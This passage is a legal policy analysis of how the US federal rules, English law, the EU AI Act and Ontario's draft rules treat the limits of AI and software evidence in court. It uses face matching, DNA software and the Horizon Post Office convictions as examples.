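However, the known answers have to come from outside the software. If a face matcher produced its own artificial night-time pictures, a flaw in its model of poor lighting could affect both the test and the result, so the test would miss it. An independent laboratory could keep the test samples and let the software run on them without revealing the answers. A person would still have to confirm that the samples resembled the evidence. That is less work than an expert does now, and a party could perhaps prove the resemblance with a written record. Clause (b) already allows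 for this, since a judge may accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

### What the draft would do for out-of-range flags

The redraft would impose duties on the party that offers the evidence, and that party could show reliability in any way that satisfies the judge. The tool would not have to produce an out-of-range flag, but a flag could help. For example, if a face matcher checks each picture's brightness, sharpness and head angle against its tested limits, the prosecution can use the record of those checks to show that the picture resembled the test set. The judge would also need the checks' error rates.

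The effect on developers would depend on how strictly judges applied the similarity test. Suppose two matchers are equally accurate, but one flags 10 percent of police searches and the other flags none. If judges exclude the flagged results and admit everything else, a prosecutor's office does better with the matcher that gives no warnings. If judges also exclude unflagged results unless someone proves that the input was in range, the matcher that gives warnings becomes more attractive, because its checks make that proof easier in the other 90 percent of searches. The draft rule would therefore encourage developers to add flags only if judges did not treat the lack of a warning as proof that the input was in range.

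A small addition to clause (c) could require the notice to state the tool's validated range, the relevant features of the input, and every warning or error the software gave while processing it. The defence would then learn, for example, that a face-search program had failed to find the eyes and that an operator had marked them by hand. The draft note includes related questions about records and disclosure, but they do not oblige anyone to hand over a warning.

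Even with that addition, Rule 707 would apply only to evidence offered at trial. If a flagged match led police to a suspect but the prosecution offered an eyewitness at trial instead of the match, clause (c) would not require notice of the match. The federal evidence rules also generally do not apply to arrest warrants, bail or sentencing, so a federal version of the COMPAS dispute would be outside Rule 707. State courts, which hear most criminal cases, would not have to follow Rule 707, though many model their rules on the federal ones.

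### A rule on hold

On May 7, 2026, the committee agreed that the changes were substantial enough to need a new round of public comment, but decided not to ask for one yet. It recommended no action on the rule and planned to hear from technologists and trial lawyers at its autumn meeting. PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules* lists the meeting for October 15 in Boston. According to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, the October symposium was to consider whether the draft was necessary and how to improve it.

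The symposium was also to cover a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes, which matters here because voice comparison cannot rule out that a voice was cloned. A party who says a recording is a deepfake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to show that the recording was more likely than not authentic. Shapiro asked how anyone could meet the first requirement if the best fakes are undetectable. Capra suggested evidence about the file's origin, such as the device it came from. Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had dealt with a deepfake challenge, which strengthened the argument for waiting.

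Both drafts look unlikely to be adopted. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. It cites concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. Bellin's abstract says the federal proposal "did not survive its public comment period" and that the states have not agreed on a solution either.

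The committee usually attaches draft minutes to its report for the Standing Committee, which must approve its proposals for publication. The Standing Committee next meets on January 5, 2027, and the papers for that meeting should include the draft minutes from Boston. In May, the committee's chair said that a deepfake rule published in the summer of 2026 could not take effect before December 1, 2028. On the same timetable, a version of Rule 707 published in the summer of 2027 would take effect in December 2029 at the earliest.

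## Duties to state limits in England, the European Union and Ontario

Rule 707, if it takes effect, would put duties on the party that offers AI evidence at trial, and Ontario's draft rules would do much the same. England and the European Union also place duties on people involved earlier. An English statutory code requires forensic laboratories to validate their methods and to disclose in their reports when they have not followed the code. The EU's AI Act will require developers to state the conditions in which their systems perform badly. However, English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not, which makes software harder to question.

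### The English presumption about computers

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer-produced document in an English criminal trial to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think the document inaccurate because of "improper use of the computer". They also had to show that the computer was operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy.

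Parliament repealed the section on the advice of the Law Commission, the official law reform body. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence on whether to change the law again, sums up the resulting presumption as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the side relying on it must prove that it worked. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that a defendant without access to the system is unlikely to have evidence of a possible fault.

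According to Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, the presumption applies to "mechanical instruments" that seem to the user to be working properly, and courts appear to treat computer networks as such instruments. The presumption is sensible for a clock, since people soon notice when one stops. The Law Commission's 1997 report relied on a similar idea, quoting a law professor's view that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by wrong data. An error caused by an untested input is neither, because the data can be genuine and the answer can look normal.

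The presumption also concerns malfunctions, but software can give a worthless answer without malfunctioning. In *Ortiz*, STRmix ran as its designers intended, and the dispute was about the sample. Section 69 might have covered that dispute better than the presumption does, because a court could have found that running a kind of sample the laboratory had never validated was improper use.

### Known faults in the Horizon cases

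Horizon was the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. It recorded the transactions of subpostmasters, who run local branches, and calculated how much cash each branch should have. When a branch had less, the Post Office often accused the subpostmaster of stealing the difference, and it brought most of the prosecutions itself.

Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015. There had been 90 convictions in the previous 11 years. The rate rose from about 8 a year to more than 50. This increase was a reason to investigate the software, but it did not prove a fault, because a better accounting system might have exposed thefts that paper accounts had hidden. To find out which explanation was right, the courts needed to know about Horizon's errors.

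Fujitsu had that information. Its support staff kept a log of known errors and could change branch accounts remotely. In autumn 2010, Fujitsu and Post Office staff discussed a bug that made some branches' own figures differ from those in the central accounts. According to a note of the discussion, the bug could affect court cases in which branches were disputing Horizon's data. Within weeks, a jury convicted Seema Misra, a subpostmaster. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for information about Horizon's reliability, but nobody had told them about the bug.

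English law already required prosecutors to disclose material that could undermine their case. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions after finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew. Parliament quashed most of the other Horizon convictions by statute in May 2024.

These defendants needed their own branches' records as well as a general list of bugs, to see whether a bug could have caused the missing sums. If they had only the list, a prosecutor could concede that Horizon had faults and still argue that none had affected their branches.

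Lord Beamish, a campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords on 10 March 2026 that the first case based on Capture, an older accounting program that ran from floppy disks, was going to the Court of Appeal (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The convicted person has died, and an elderly widower is waiting for the result while the Post Office opposes the appeal.

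Reversing the burden of proof might not have prevented the Horizon convictions. The Post Office could have tried to satisfy section 69 with a statement from a Fujitsu employee that the system was working, and a Fujitsu engineer did testify against Misra. Such a statement is useful only if the defence can check it against the error records. But a prosecutor who has to prove reliability has more reason to ask the supplier for those records.

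### The call for evidence and its aftermath

The Ministry of Justice's call for evidence closed on 15 April 2025. In September 2026 the ministry still promised, on the call's web page, a summary of the responses "in due course".

Successive governments have resisted changing the presumption mainly because almost every case involves computers. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* quotes ministers from two governments, who warned that a change could delay trials and impede prosecutors. Their concern is reasonable, because trials would take much longer and be hardly any more accurate if prosecutors had to prove the reliability of every phone that carried a text message.

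The ministry would separate evidence that software generates from evidence that a device merely records. Its examples of the first group include output from accounting programs and automated fraud detection, and it wants reform to cover AI. The reform would exclude photographs, messages, phone extraction reports and breathalyser readouts.

Excluding breathalysers is hard to justify on that basis, because they calculate their results and can have programming faults, as New Jersey's Alcotest did. A better reason would be that breathalysers already have extensive checks, but then reform should cover any machine that lacks them.

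Probable Futures, a research project on police use of AI, proposes that prosecutors and software developers bear the burden of proving reliability. It also proposes that prosecutors treat the errors of probabilistic technology as important exculpatory evidence, meaning evidence that helps the defence. The second proposal would be useful even if the presumption stayed, because prosecutors who treated an out-of-range flag this way would have to disclose it without being asked.

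In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti, supported by Beamish and others, proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would restore section 69. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, backed requirements for admitting computer evidence in its briefing *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026). According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) for 11 February, Chakrabarti argued that flaws can be very difficult for a lone defendant to detect, but she withdrew the amendment after the minister hinted at a possible compromise.

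By the March debate, peers expected a change to the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. Baroness Kidron called the change a "quick fix" that would leave the presumption in place. She asked how someone harmed by a computer error could prove the error without proper access to the system.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee agreed at its June 2026 meeting that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law (*Minutes*, 2026). The rules can make a party disclose a program's limits, but the judge must find the authority to exclude the result elsewhere. At the same meeting, the committee signed *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which left the part on expert evidence unchanged. Most of the amendments took effect on 5 October.

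### What English experts must disclose

The rules on experts already come close to requiring an out-of-range flag. Experts must state in their report any qualification their opinion needs, and include whatever the court needs to decide whether the opinion is reliable enough to admit. The party calling the expert must disclose anything it knows of that could reasonably be thought to undermine the opinion. Under a practice direction, guidance that courts follow alongside the rules, judges should consider whether an expert has properly allowed for the margin of uncertainty in a test result.

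Under these rules, the analyst in *Ortiz* should have stated in the report that there might be a sixth contributor. The defence would then have had the doubt in writing instead of having to draw it out through questioning. The duty applies to the sample in the case, but it works only if the expert recognises the problem, so an analyst who sincerely counts five contributors would have no doubt to report.

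In June 2026, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee also agreed that it would help if expert reports named any regulation that applies to the expert, or stated that there is none. It postponed a final decision until the family courts' equivalent committee had decided on a similar proposal. A statement that nobody regulates the expert would be only a standing warning, but it could prompt a lawyer to ask who had checked the method.

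### The Forensic Science Regulator's code

In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's code of practice has had statutory force since October 2023. The code imposes duties on anyone who carries out a forensic activity it covers, whether a police unit or a private laboratory. It does not yet cover every forensic activity.

Validation under the code starts with the intended use. The laboratory sets out what the investigators and courts need from the method, turns that into requirements it can test, and decides in advance what results would be acceptable. It then tests the method on material that represents its casework and records the limits it finds. If another organisation has already validated the method, the laboratory must still show that the method works when its own staff use it.

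This order of work should produce a validated range. A laboratory that expects samples from up to five people has to test such samples, and a poor result at five should lead it to set the limit at four. Jin and colleagues found that the US standard for DNA software does not ensure this.

In reports for court, practitioners must declare whether they have complied with the code. If they have not, they must explain how they departed from it and what they did to reduce the risk. For example, an analyst who ran a six-person mixture on software validated for five should disclose that the method was not validated for the sample. This disclosure would flag the particular input, although a person rather than the software would write it. The danger is that a laboratory pastes a standard paragraph about its accreditation into every report without checking the sample.

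A court may take a failure to follow the code into account, but the failure does not automatically exclude the evidence. The regulator can investigate a laboratory whose work creates a substantial risk to justice, order it to make changes or stop the activity, and seek an injunction if it refuses. The regulator can use these powers before anyone challenges the laboratory's results at trial. They are better suited to correcting a bad method than to catching one bad sample, because the regulator does not read every report.

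### The plan for police biometrics

The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), published on 4 November, commits the government to creating a statutory framework with specific powers and obligations for the police and other public bodies that use facial recognition. A new independent body will take over and expand the work of existing overseers, monitor compliance and enforce standards.

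The Home Office also promises rigorous independent testing for bias by age, gender and race, and a legal code of practice written in consultation with the new body. In extreme cases the body could seek an injunction to stop a force from using the technology. An injunction would be a much stronger check than the current guidance, which some investigators did not know about when inspectors visited.

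Testing for bias does not establish a validated range. Suppose a face matcher returns a stranger in 20 percent of searches with dark images, whatever the person's age, gender or race. It would pass a test for bias but still be dangerous to use on dark images. A matcher could also pass such a test on good photographs, while its error rates differed widely between groups on poor ones. The tests would need to cover the kinds of image that police submit, with separate results for each group.

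Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that the government's consultation had suggested the new body might set standards "to assure scientific validity". The body could use that power to require tested limits on image quality, and a flag when a probe image falls outside them. But important details are missing. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, asks who will determine how well each application works, how national technical standards will emerge, and which safeguards will be in the statute and which in the code. As of 17 November, the government had not yet put the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the framework, before Parliament.

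### Which police and court tools the AI Act covers

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on the provider, usually the developer, and some on the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system. The strictest duties short of a ban apply to "high-risk" systems. In criminal justice these include:

- remote biometric identification, such as a police search for an unknown face in a database;
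- tools that police, prosecutors or prison services use to evaluate the reliability of evidence;
- tools they use to assess the risk that someone will offend or reoffend, if the assessment is not based solely on profiling or personality traits (the Act bans those that are);
- tools that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case.

A face search fits the first category easily, and a tool like COMPAS would fit the third or fourth depending on who used it. DNA software is harder to classify. A likelihood ratio expresses the strength of the evidence, which could count as evaluating its reliability. On a narrower reading, that category covers tools that check existing evidence, such as a detector of faked recordings, but not tools that produce new findings. The program must also meet the Act's definition of AI, which excludes software that only follows rules written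 by people, so a breath tester with a fixed formula would probably not qualify.

If police use a separate AI program to decide whether a probe image is good enough for a reliable face match, that program may itself fall into the high-risk category for tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence. Its developer would then have to state the program's limits too. This is sensible because detectors miss many unsuitable inputs, but it might discourage small developers from offering such checks.

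### What the developer must tell the user

A high-risk system must come with instructions for use that state the level of accuracy the developer tested, the metric used, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how the system performs for particular groups and what input data it needs. These requirements are close to a legal duty to publish a validated range.

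The instructions for a hypothetical face matcher might include this statement: "Tested on frontal images with at least 60 pixels between the eyes. Below 30 pixels, the software misses about half of true matches." An operator then submits a frame with 22 pixels between the eyes. The developer has met the duty to describe the limit even if the software accepts the frame and returns a name without a warning, so the Act's clearest requirement is for a general statement, not a flag. The software could easily measure the distance and print a warning, since it already has to find the eyes.

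Two other parts of the Act could support such a warning. The system must be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, guard against over-relying on it, and disregard its output. A regulator could reasonably decide that nobody can do this for a face matcher that hides a failed check. The Act's preamble also mentions, as a possible way to make a system robust, a mechanism that safely interrupts it when it operates outside predetermined boundaries. That describes abstention almost exactly, but a preamble guides interpretation without creating a duty.

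The Act also requires police, as deployers, to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and, as far as they control the input data, make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Police decide whether to submit a picture from a shopkeeper's camera, and a regulator could hold them responsible for that choice, though they could argue that they do not control the camera's quality.

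For biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt the police from this requirement as disproportionate. Police may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone based solely on a retrospective face search. This makes the lead-only rule law, but the word "solely" leaves a gap. If the search returns a lookalike and a witness then picks that person from a line-up, the decision no longer rests solely on the search, even though the witness's choice adds little to the evidence.

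### When the Act's duties start, and who enforces them

The high-risk duties for these uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, largely because the technical standards that developers need were late. Systems already on the market by the new date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A police force could therefore use an existing face matcher for several more years before its developer has to supply the instructions.

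National market surveillance authorities will enforce the duties. For police systems, the authority will generally be the data protection regulator. Market surveillance authorities can demand documents, order corrections and have a system withdrawn. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though each country decides to what extent public authorities can be fined.

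The Act gives defendants less than it gives the police. Anyone can complain to the authority and, subject to exceptions, a person significantly affected by a decision may ask the deployer to explain the part a high-risk system played in it. But the developer gives the instructions to the police, not to the defence, and the Act does not exclude evidence from a system that breaks the rules. National law determines whether the defence sees the instructions and what a court does about a breach.

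The instructions could still help defendants outside the EU. Cognitec, whose software searches Britain's Police National Database, is a German company. If it writes instructions for EU police that state the limits of the same software, an English defence lawyer would have good reason to ask for them.

### Ontario's draft rules

Ontario's proposed rules would apply in civil cases, so they would not cover a prosecution based on a face match. They could apply later if, for example, someone sued the police for wrongful arrest and the police offered the match to justify it. Peter Lauwers, a judge of the province's Court of Appeal, chairs the committee that developed the rules. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, describes the proposals from a summary Lauwers provided in October.

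When a party acknowledges that AI produced its evidence, the court may require it to identify the system, its training data, and the inputs and prompts. The court may also ask for proof of validity and reliability. If the court finds that AI produced material that a party had not disclosed as AI-generated, that material would be presumed inadmissible. This usefully encourages disclosure, because a party that hides its use of AI risks losing the evidence.

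The rules would let the judge compare the input with the tests, which the EU's instructions leave to the user. A judge who asks for the probe image and the validation studies can see whether the studies included similar images. But the word "may" leaves this to the judge's discretion, and the summary mentions no duty to disclose an out-of-range flag unasked. Sampling bias, one of the committee's two priorities on bias, also matters because a system whose data came from an unsuitable sample may perform badly on the people in the case.

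The most delicate question was whether parties should have to disclose their prompts. Lauwers gives the example of asking an AI system to compare an employee's lack of productivity, rather than productivity, with that of colleagues, which could slant the answer. But prompts can reveal a lawyer's strategy, and legal privilege may protect them, so the draft would not automatically require disclosure. A party could keep its prompts secret and risk having the judge exclude the evidence. A similar arrangement might suit developers who treat their validation data as a trade secret, as long as the judge is willing to exclude the evidence.

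A separate reform planned in Ontario could affect whether warnings reach the other side. Instead of disclosing all relevant documents, a party would disclose those it relies on and those it knows the other side would need. A party would not normally rely on a record showing that its software had flagged the input. The record should fall into the second group, but only if the party understands what the record means.

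After consulting the profession, the committee sent Attorney General Doug Downey a set of rules that Lauwers called "seriously amended." At the start of November 2026, Lauwers expected the revised text to appear that month. Its wording could differ from the summary, especially on whether a judge may or must ask for proof of reliability.

### One dark photograph under each set of rules

These laws put the duty on different people, and each law leaves out someone who might know that an input is unsuitable:

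| Law | Who has the duty | Does it require a flag on the input? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| English rules on experts | The expert and the party calling them | Yes, if they know of the problem | The trial judge |
| Forensic Science Regulator's code | The laboratory and its practitioners | Yes, if it makes the work non-compliant | The regulator; courts may consider a breach |
| UK plan for police biometrics | Police and other public bodies | Not yet decided | A new oversight body, partly through the courts |
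| EU AI Act | The developer, with some duties on the user | Not expressly | National authorities |
| Ontario's draft civil rules | The party offering the evidence | Only if the judge asks | The trial judge |

Suppose police in London run the face from the dark car-park frame through face-recognition software, which fails to find the eyes. An operator marks them by hand, and the search produces a suspect. If the prosecution then relies on other evidence, it needs no expert on the face match, so the rules on expert reports do not apply. As in the Horizon prosecutions, the defence depends on the prosecutor to recognise that the failure to find the eyes could undermine the case, and to disclose it.

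Once the new duties apply in an EU country, the developer should warn the police in the instructions that dark images reduce accuracy. The Act also requires biometric identification systems to log the input data for any search that produces a match and the people who verified the match. If national law gave the defence this log, it would have a better chance of finding out how the search began. But the Act does not expressly require the log to include the software's first failure to find the eyes.
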